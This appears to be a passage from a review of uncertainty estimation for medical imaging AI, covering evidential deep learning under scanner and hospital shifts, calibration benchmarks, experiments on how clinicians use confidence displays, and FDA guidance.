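Suppose two hospitals each see 100 patients with the same faint shadow at the base of a lung. Radiologists at the first report fluid in 80 of them. Radiologists at the second report fluid only when there is enough to treat, so they report it in 30. A network trained at the first hospital should give fluid a probability of 0.80 on these images, with little ignorance. It gives the same output at the second hospital, where 0.80 is far too high. Only labels from the second hospital can reveal the error. A change in disease prevalence can go unnoticed in the same way.

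For the other three changes, the network's response depends on which features it has learned. Blur can remove fine detail that the network uses as evidence, which should raise the ignorance mass. Noise can create false detail that the network treats as evidence. The original EDL loss does not ensure that the ignorance mass will rise in either case.

In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show how much the learned features matter for detecting unfamiliar images. They tested eight uncertainty methods, none of them evidential, on fetal ultrasound. Some networks learned the clinical task of recognising four standard views of the fetus. Others learned to identify the scanner model, the image type or the mother's weight group from the same images. The researchers then used each network's uncertainty to detect images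 from two outside sources, one with similar scanners and one with less advanced ones.

With almost every method, networks trained to identify scanners were best at detecting the outside images, while networks trained to recognise views were best at detecting unfamiliar views from the original source. A diagnostic network may therefore be able to flag an unseen disease but not images from a new scanner.

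That is not always a fault. Wong and colleagues also used the uncertainty scores to decide which images the view classifier should leave to a person. The scores from the scanner networks did worse at this than those from the view networks, probably because the classifier still labelled many views correctly on images from another scanner. But its accuracy fell at both outside sources, most of all on images from the less advanced scanners, so a hospital can't assume that changing scanners is harmless.

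### Blood smears under blur and noise

Hasan and colleagues tested four methods on damaged blood-smear images: ordinary softmax, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes per image, EDL with its penalty on evidence for wrong diagnoses, and EDL without that penalty. They used the same 18-layer network design for all four and trained each one five times with different random seeds.

The researchers tested each method on 3,242 images from a separate collection, both clean and in 12 altered versions (blur, brightness changes, stain changes and noise, each at three strengths). Every method received the same altered images. Training had included flips and small rotations but none of these alterations.

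The table shows averages over the five runs and, for the altered images, over the three strengths. The error-detection AUROC uses the ignorance mass for EDL, entropy for softmax and mutual information for dropout.

| Images | Measure | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | EDL without penalty | EDL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Clean | ECE | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.149 |
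| Clean | Error-detection AUROC | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Blur | Accuracy | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Blur | ECE | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.150 | 0.157 |
| Blur | Error-detection AUROC | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.978 |
| Brightness | Accuracy | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.868 |
| Brightness | ECE | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.131 | 0.136 |
| Brightness | Error-detection AUROC | 0.945 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
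| Stain | Accuracy | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.685 |
| Stain | ECE | 0.255 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| Stain | Error-detection AUROC | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| Noise | Accuracy | 0.432 | 0.471 | 0.526 | 0.513 |
| Noise | ECE | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.317 | 0.337 |
| Noise | Error-detection AUROC | 0.783 | 0.734 | 0.806 | 0.830 |

On clean images, softmax was best on all four reliability measures, which were calibration, error detection, the Brier score and AURC. Its lead in AURC and error detection means little, because the methods made only about three to five errors per run. Its lead in calibration is much larger and does not depend on those few errors.

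The ranking of methods on altered images depended on the type of alteration. Dropout had the lowest calibration error under blur and brightness changes, and EDL without the penalty had the lowest under stain changes and noise. Softmax detected errors best under blur and brightness changes, dropout under stain changes, and EDL with the penalty under noise.

Under noise, even the lowest average calibration error was 0.317, with an accuracy of only 53%, so no hospital could rely on these probabilities. EDL seems to have done better than softmax under noise because it was already underconfident on clean images, not because it became less confident as the images got worse. If nearly all of the calibration error under noise was overconfidence, a method's average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error. That gives 0.85 for EDL with the penalty, the same as on clean images. By the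 same reasoning, softmax confidence fell from 0.996 to 0.93. The ignorance mass was still useful for ranking diagnoses, since it was usually higher for wrong ones than for right ones.

The experiment did not include temperature scaling or ensembles. Temperature scaling might not have easily fixed the problem. In the one run with detailed results, the saved networks classified every validation image correctly, so the best-fitting temperature would have been zero. A developer would need harder images to fit a useful temperature.

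None of the 390 statistical comparisons between methods could have reached significance, because each used only five pairs of runs. Even when one method wins all five, the p-value is no lower than 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. After correction for 390 comparisons, a significant result would have required at least 14 pairs. The experiment therefore shows neither that the methods differ nor that they are equivalent.

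Results also depended on which epoch's network was saved. In one softmax run, saving the network with the best Brier score on validation images, instead of the best accuracy, raised accuracy under medium noise by 8 percentage points and cut the calibration error by 0.107. The average accuracy gap between softmax and the better EDL version under noise was 9 points, so a different rule for saving networks might have changed the ranking.

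Both image collections came from Tehran, so the experiment does not test performance in a distant hospital, and Hasan and colleagues do not claim that the alterations reproduce real microscope faults. Li, Nan and colleagues (2022) report in *Region-based evidential deep learning to quantify uncertainty and improve robustness* that an evidential network for outlining brain tumours was robust to noise and image corruption. Their experiment has a similar limit, because they created the corrupted scans from a single public dataset.

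### Unseen retinal diseases

The strongest results for evidential methods come from retinal images. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, trained an evidential network called UIOS on 6,016 retinal photographs covering eight common conditions and normal eyes. They then tested whether its ignorance mass was high for other diseases.

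UIOS flags an image for an ophthalmologist if its ignorance mass is at least 0.1158. With nine classes, an image needs about 69 units of evidence to avoid a flag. The researchers chose this threshold on 2,008 held-out images of the known conditions, using a score that gave twice as much weight to flagging wrong diagnoses as to leaving correct ones unflagged. They used no unseen diseases to set it, which makes the test more realistic.

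UIOS flagged 86.7% of 1,380 images of unseen diseases from the same five clinics, compared with 9.8% of test images of known conditions, so its AUROC for detecting unseen diseases is at least 0.78. The evidential classifier that Wang, Duell and colleagues tested on retinal OCT scans had a lower AUROC of 0.669, although the diseases and images were different.

The training loss may have helped. It adds a term, $-\ln b_k$, where $b_k$ is the belief in the correct diagnosis. This term keeps shrinking as the ignorance mass approaches zero, so minimizing it lowers that mass on familiar images. Shen and colleagues likewise found that detection of unfamiliar photographs tended to be better in settings with very little ignorance on familiar ones.

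The preprint version, *Uncertainty-inspired Open Set Learning for Retinal Anomaly Identification* (2023), lists how often UIOS and four other methods flagged each kind of image. Test-time augmentation classifies several altered copies of an image and measures how much the predictions vary. The second set of unseen diseases comes from the public JSIEC collection.

| Method | Unseen diseases, same clinics | Unseen diseases, JSIEC | Poor-quality photographs | OCT scans | Everyday photographs |
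|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIOS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 89.4% | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Softmax entropy | 82.6% | 83.3% | 84.6% | 2.7% | 44.9% |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 81.1% | 71.1% | 5.5% | 83.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 72.0% | 69.9% | 54.3% | 1.4% | 73.6% |
| Test-time augmentation | 56.3% | 58.4% | 55.6% | 26.1% | 48.9% |

UIOS's large gains over softmax entropy are on images that are not retinal photographs. Softmax gave low uncertainty to almost all the OCT scans, as it can on inputs far from its training data. But a hospital can keep OCT scans out of a photograph classifier by checking which machine produced them. Flagging unseen diseases is harder and more important, and on that task UIOS was 4 percentage points ahead of softmax entropy on one dataset and 1 point behind on the other.

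Even these small differences are hard to interpret. Each method has its own threshold, and a stricter threshold flags more images of every kind. The tables report only for UIOS what share of known-disease images was flagged, so it is unclear whether the other methods raised more or fewer false alarms. The ensemble was also weaker than a standard deep ensemble. To save time, the researchers combined versions of one network from different points in a single training run, which are likely to be more alike than separately trained networks.

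False alarms were more common on less typical images of known diseases. UIOS flagged 23.2% of such images from JSIEC and 47.6% of a set showing early or ambiguous signs. Its diagnosis was correct for almost two thirds of the flagged images in each set. If 50 of 1,000 patients like those in JSIEC had a disease that UIOS had never seen, it would flag about 41 of them, along with about 220 of the 950 patients with known conditions or normal eyes. Only about one in six flagged patients would have an unseen disease, although UIOS would have misdiagnosed some of the others.

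### A new scanner can look like a new disease

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2024) later applied the same approach to OCT scans in *Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images*. Their system, FMUE, builds on RETFound, a large network already trained on retinal images. They trained it to recognise 11 categories, including normal eyes, using scans from two devices by the same manufacturer. To set the threshold, they removed the most uncertain validation images one at a time until either accuracy on the remaining images or the share of diseased eyes among them fell below its starting level.

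| Images | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known conditions, original clinic | 19,046 | 9.9% |
| Unseen diseases, original clinic | 6,656 | 84.7% |
| Known conditions, five public datasets | 7,416 | 47.9% |
| Unseen diseases, outside sources | 497 | 89.6% |

On scans from the original clinic, FMUE separated known from unseen diseases about as well as UIOS did on photographs. On the public datasets, which came from several types of OCT device, most of them new to the network, FMUE flagged nearly half the scans of known conditions. Its diagnosis was correct for 84% of those flagged scans. Peng and colleagues suggest the difference in devices may be the cause and plan to train on scans from more devices.

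These flags caught about two thirds of the diagnostic errors in the public datasets, but flagging the same number of scans at random would have caught nearly half. The paper's overall figure does not match its figures for the five individual datasets, which imply that FMUE flagged 58% of the scans. Whichever is right, a clinic with a different device would gain much less from the software than the original clinic.

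The ignorance mass could still serve as an alarm for the hospital as a whole. If FMUE flagged 48 of the first 100 scans at a new clinic instead of the expected 10, the staff would know that something had changed without labelling any images. They would not know whether the diagnoses were wrong, and they would get no warning if only the labelling habits differed.

Image selection probably also inflated the original clinic's results. Peng and colleagues excluded poor-quality scans, uncertain diagnoses and patients with a second retinal disease from the known conditions. A clinic would see all of these in daily use, so the false alarm rate there would probably be above 9.9%. The researchers compared FMUE with UIOS and RETFound, but not with an ensemble or with RETFound's own softmax confidence as a way to flag images.

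Studies described as "cross-dataset" do not always test on images from new sources. *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (El Bellaj, Benradi and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.6% accuracy for an evidential network trained on a mixture of three retinal datasets. The test images came from the same mixture, so the result does not show how the network would perform at a new hospital.

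### Against ensembles on outside images

Wang and colleagues also compared UIOS with the ensemble on known diseases in the JSIEC images, which they describe as coming from a different source. The average F1 score was 87.2% for UIOS and 85.0% for the ensemble. After each method removed the images it flagged, the scores were 97.0% and 93.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On the images with early or ambiguous signs, UIOS scored clearly higher, with 77.2% against 64.1% before removal and 91.9% against 78.1% afterwards. Part of that difference comes from better initial diagnoses rather than better uncertainty scores. The ensemble was again the kind that needs less computation.

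Ensemble uncertainty can also help identify errors on outside data. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) trained networks to outline breast tumours on one ultrasound dataset and tested them on another. Accuracy dropped significantly, and regions with higher uncertainty were less accurate. But average uncertainty stayed low, so most of each image still had a confident label. Deep ensembles were better calibrated than dropout alone. The study did not test an evidential network.

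A model can remain accurate at a new hospital while its uncertainty estimates become less reliable. In the brain tumour study by Guennoun and colleagues, the tumour outlines were as good at the second hospital as at the first, with median Dice scores of 0.92 to 0.93 for both the evidential ensembles and dropout. But the evidential intervals contained the reference tumour volume much less often at the second hospital, and checking only the outlines would not have revealed this.

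### How far does calibration carry over?

Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks of two common designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford dataset. They tested them on about 1,800 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from another hospital system. The task was to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The researchers fitted the temperatures on CheXpert and did not adjust them for the new images.

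| Network and finding | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | ECE, MIMIC-CXR, raw | ECE, MIMIC-CXR, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

The networks distinguished ill from healthy patients less well on the outside images in all four cases. The original temperatures barely changed the calibration error on those images. A loss of accuracy was also a poor guide to a loss of calibration. DenseNet's AUROC fell most for pneumothorax, but its calibration error was twice as large for effusion as for pneumothorax.

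Labelling may explain part of the error for effusion. When a CheXpert label was "uncertain", Zhang and colleagues counted the finding as present for training, but they left images with uncertain labels out of the outside test. The networks therefore learned a broader definition of effusion than the one used in the test, which could have made their probabilities too high. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, an evidential network trained on the same labels would have had the same error, and its ignorance mass would not have indicated it.

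DenseNet may also have learned a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most influenced its confident answers. In 15 of 18 correct detections of pneumothorax, the map centred on the upper right lung, and all eight false alarms showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the network had learned where pneumothorax usually appears in CheXpert rather than what it looks like. Only a handful of images support this, but evidential methods could have the same problem. An evidential network with this shortcut would find a familiar pattern in a healthy lung and could output strong evidence for disease, with little ignorance.

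A wider test shows that good calibration on the original dataset does not identify the best method for data from other sources. In MVC-Bench, Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven calibration approaches on an original dataset and again on datasets from other sources, using retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

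Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation was −0.06, meaning that if one method was better calibrated than another on the original data, it was also better on the outside data slightly less than half the time. None of the comparisons showed significant agreement, but with only seven methods to rank, a single comparison needs nearly perfect agreement to be significant. The average near zero is therefore more informative. Calibration error rose on the outside data in most cases. The main exceptions were two methods that use the original model's predictions from before it was adapted to the medical task, and they improved in only some cases.

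MVC-Bench used vision-language models adapted with just 16 images per class and included no evidential methods or ensembles, so its exact figures may not apply to those methods. But a developer who chooses between EDL, temperature scaling and an ensemble by their calibration at one hospital has the same problem, and needs labelled images from the next hospital to check whether that choice is still the best one there.

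## Do clinicians decide better when shown uncertainty?

An uncertainty score that ranks errors well still does patients no good if doctors make the same decisions after seeing it. Some clinicians do ask for information about uncertainty. A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "The software will never say that it doesn't know", and a doctor in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted "shades of confidence" as well as a score.

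No one appears to have published an experiment comparing clinicians' decisions when they see belief-function outputs with their decisions when they see softmax confidence. The closest evidence comes from experiments with ordinary probabilities, confidence labels and sets of diagnoses.

### Probabilities beside chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, some with the software's probability for each finding and some without it. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. Every radiologist first studied 50 examples of the software's output. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

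The software had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists paid attention to it, since the average gap between their probabilities and the software's shrank by 18%. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines benefit in some cases with harm in others. Seeing the software's probability improved radiologists' decisions when it was close to zero, meaning the software was confident that the finding was absent, but made them worse when it was in the middle of the range. It also improved the decisions of radiologists who were unsure on their own, and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that the finding was absent.

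Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. The radiologists gave the software's output too little weight, but in the model this alone cannot make decisions worse. The harm comes from the radiologists treating the output as independent of their own reading, although both rely on the same X-ray.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, dismisses it and puts the chance of the finding at 10%. The software outputs 50% because of the same shadow. That output is four times the odds implied by the 20% base rate. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent therefore multiplies their own odds by four and moves from 10% to 31%, even though the 10% already took the shadow into account. Entering one X-ray twice into Dempster's rule overstates the evidence in the same way.

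A belief interval would not show the radiologist how much evidence the two readings share. But it might have helped by showing when a 50% output came from poor training rather than an ambiguous image, because the radiologist would then have good reason to disregard that output.

The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the software alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the software's output. They add that assisted reading would be best far more often if radiologists correctly combined their own reading with that output, so training might change the conclusion. Because no group saw the software's diagnosis without its probability, the experiment tests AI advice as a whole, not the benefit of showing how uncertain that advice is.

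### Does low confidence curb over-reliance?

Doctors who follow wrong AI advice can do much worse than they would alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study in which suggestions that wrongly indicated no cancer cut radiologists' median sensitivity by 32 percentage points. A warning that the AI is uncertain might prevent some of these errors. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition that can lead to oesophageal cancer, the software's predictions were often unstable in the cases where wrong advice misled the examiners. The examiners saw no confidence score, and the paper recommends testing one.

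*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested diagnostic software with 28 clinicians who diagnose or treat breast cancer. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at each stage. They first worked alone, then saw the software's diagnosis, and then saw its probabilities too. Later stages added the tumour's location. When the highest probability was below 90%, trust was 0.16 points lower and agreement 0.19 points lower, on five-point scales, than when the software gave a diagnosis without a probability. Clinicians also took longer to read the images. Probabilities of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time.

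According to the abstract, high confidence also led to over-reliance and lower accuracy, but the paper's figures don't support this. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). These p-values imply standard errors of about 0.6 and 21 points, whereas the two standard errors are nearly equal for every other outcome. Swapping the p-values makes both standard errors about 3.7 points, so the paper probably printed them the wrong way round. The significant drop would then be for the low-confidence images, which are likely to be harder anyway. The study is reasonable evidence that low confidence makes clinicians more cautious, but not that it makes them more accurate.

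AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers received advice from language models. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions. Image difficulty could also explain this result, because if the models were most confident on easy images, the same association would appear even if readers did not benefit from seeing the models' confidence.

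In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, seeing the software's confidence barely changed clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. They rated it at 7.82 on average when the software showed high confidence and 7.69 when it showed low confidence, compared with 7.54 and 7.47 when they could not see the software's confidence. The display therefore widened the gap by only about 0.06 points. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a non-clinical study, points out that both people and AI systems tend to be miscalibrated, so taking the final answer from whichever of the doctor and the software is more confident may not work as well in practice as in theory.

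Uncertainty information can also increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of outlines that software had drawn on MRI scans, with and without uncertainty information.

| | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
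| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Reading became faster in this study, whereas low confidence slowed it in the ultrasound study, possibly because uncertainty about an outline can direct a doctor to the doubtful edges, while a low probability for a whole image does not show where to look. The higher quality ratings are less reassuring, because greater trust benefits patients only when the software is reliable enough to justify it. Uncertainty information does not improve the outline itself, so if the outlines were equally good in both conditions, the physicians rated the same work more generously when shown uncertainty.

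A fixed rule can also combine the software's decision with the doctor's. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four junior radiologists each read 300 screening examinations, first alone and then with marked lesions and a cancer risk score from 0 to 100. The paper reports better performance in every scenario with AI. However, its main result, a rise in AUROC from 0.830 to 0.884, came from a rule that took the more severe of the radiologist's and the software's decisions, so it does not measure the effect of showing radiologists the score. Such a rule would normally cause more false alarms, yet the paper reports fewer, so the result needs confirmation. The score also measured the risk of cancer, not the software's uncertainty about that risk.

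Showing clinicians an uncertainty estimate cannot help them if the estimate is uninformative. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three general-purpose AI models to rate their confidence in their diagnoses. The correlations with dermatologists' confidence on the same images were only 0.05, 0.08 and 0.18. A doctor who relied on these ratings would get almost no warning about the cases that dermatologists found difficult.

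### When an interval changes the decision

Suppose an evidential network assigns a lung nodule a belief of 0.55 in cancer and 0.15 in a benign cause, leaving an ignorance mass of 0.30. The software could display this as "70% malignant" or as "55% to 85% malignant".

The doctor can operate now or wait three months. Suppose a needless operation does 65 units of harm and leaving a cancer for three months does 35. If the probability of cancer is 70%, operating has an expected harm of 0.30 × 65 = 19.5 and waiting has 0.70 × 35 = 24.5, so a doctor who sees only "70%" should operate. The threshold for surgery is 65%, where the two expected harms are equal.

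The interval gives the doctor a reason to repeat the scan before deciding, which "70% malignant" alone does not. If a new image would move the probability to either 55% or 85%, with equal chances, the doctor would wait at 55%, with an expected harm of 19.25, and operate at 85%, with an expected harm of 9.75. The average is 14.5, which is 5 units lower than operating at once, so the scan is worthwhile if it does less than 5 units of harm itself. If the 70% instead came from thousands of nodules with the same appearance, another similar image would leave it at 70% and would not reduce the expected harm.

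For a suspicious mole, these two displays could lead to the same action. If a dermatologist removes every mole with at least a 10% chance of being melanoma, both 70% and the whole interval are far above the threshold, so the interval would take longer to read without changing the decision.

An uncertainty interval is most useful when it includes the treatment threshold and the doctor can get more information. It also has to be trustworthy, and a belief interval is not guaranteed to be.

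Doctors could also use the interval badly. With an ignorance mass of 0.30, its ends are 15 percentage points above and below the probability. A surgeon who compared only the upper end with the 65% threshold that follows from the harms would operate whenever the probability exceeded 50%, while one who compared only the lower end would wait until it exceeded 80%.

### A number, an interval, a refusal or a request

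Software could present the ignorance mass for the nodule in at least four ways. No study seems to have compared them, so the problems in the table are predictions.

| Display | Main advantage | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| "70% malignant, 30% unknown" | Shows ignorance separately | The numbers add up to 100%, so a benign nodule seems impossible |
| "55% to 85% malignant" | Shows whether the treatment threshold is in doubt | Doctors may take it for a 95% confidence interval |
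| "No diagnosis given" | Removes advice that could mislead | Doctors may take the refusal as a sign of disease, or of health |
| "Please repeat the scan" | Suggests something to do | A new image of an unseen disease would be just as unfamiliar |

The first problem is double counting, because the 70% already includes half of the 30% ignorance mass. Showing the three masses (55% malignant, 15% benign, 30% uncommitted) avoids this, but then the doctor has no single probability to compare with a threshold.

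*Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, recommends flagging ambiguous cases for further evaluation and refusing to answer when the model lacks knowledge. Many clinicians seem to agree. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about software that prescribes drugs, not software that reads images. The survey covered two scenarios, one in which the medical evidence did not clearly favour any treatment and one in which the software had data on too few similar patients.

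| Preferred display | Ambiguous case | Too few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

This is the best available evidence that clinicians care about the distinction an ignorance mass is supposed to capture, though even for the unfamiliar patient, fewer than half wanted no recommendation. The clinicians, most of them from one hospital system, were stating preferences about imagined cases, and they might not decide better with the displays they chose. Software can also offer the right display only if it separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly.

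The chest X-ray results somewhat support withholding advice, because radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain probabilities. But *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) points out that this strategy assumes clinicians will decide as they would have without AI. They may not if they have become used to AI advice or try to guess why it is missing.

### Sets of diagnoses

Evidential classifiers can also output a set of diagnoses, as conformal prediction does. The set resembles a differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations that doctors already use. Most experiments on how people use such sets are non-clinical.

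Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial using non-medical tasks. People were more accurate when shown conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, than when shown fixed-size sets with the same coverage. The variation in set size therefore helped them decide. The comparison does not show that sets are better than calibrated probabilities.

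Large prediction sets are less helpful. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* found that sets helped people overall but that conformal prediction can produce very large ones. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels that several experts gave to the same cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the correct class but often added unlikely ones. A doctor might order needless tests to rule these out, or learn to ignore the longer sets.

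It is also unclear how a doctor should use a set of possible diagnoses, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues. Suppose the software outputs "pneumonia or heart failure". The chance of pneumonia could be 85% or 15%, and a doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics needs to know which. With a calibrated probability, the doctor can compare the expected results of each treatment. Belief masses fall between a set and a probability, since they can support a set while showing how much evidence favours each member.

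Results from laypeople may not carry over to doctors. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin disease that explained its answers in plain language. Polished explanations could persuade users of a wrong diagnosis, but much less so if they had clinical training. Training might also change how people respond to uncertainty shown as intervals or sets.

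### Responsibility and regulation

Warning clinicians that software is uncertain can prevent errors, but it can also shift some blame onto them. LaRocco and colleagues asked respondents who was responsible after a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that software had prescribed. In two versions of the story, the software reported its confidence and a clinician approved the prescription. Respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible when the confidence was low than when it was high, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5. They still held the organisations behind the software more responsible than the individuals.

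We can reasonably expect a doctor to take more care after a useful warning. But a developer could protect itself by showing wide uncertainty intervals on most images, which would give doctors more responsibility without telling them which images need extra attention. Reporting how often the software warns doctors, and how often it is wrong when it does, would reveal this problem.

US regulators have so far focused more on a device's overall performance than on the uncertainty of each diagnosis. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the draft encourages clear labelling of how the AI works, its limitations and how to use it. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft refers to measures such as AUROC and sensitivity, and to studies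 of repeatability and reproducibility as a way to quantify uncertainty in a device's output.

Repeatable outputs don't show whether a model has enough evidence for a diagnosis. A classifier that labels every scan of the same tuberculosis patient "95% pneumonia" is perfectly repeatable but wrong. LaRocco and colleagues likewise criticise the draft for relying on average accuracy, subgroup results and summary documents, none of which shows a clinician how uncertain the software's prediction is for the current patient.

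The draft does allow such information. The consultancy Emergo by UL expects manufacturers to consider displaying confidence levels and requiring users to check outputs that fall below a threshold. None of these accounts mentions a requirement to report ignorance separately from ambiguity. The FDA has put the final guidance on the B-list of its publication agenda, which is for lower-priority documents.

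Emergo by UL also says the draft emphasizes testing whether users can interpret a device's output correctly. A developer who wants to display belief intervals therefore has good reason to run the missing experiment. The developer could show doctors the same images and diagnoses with either a calibrated probability or a belief interval, then compare their errors, reading times and requests for further tests.
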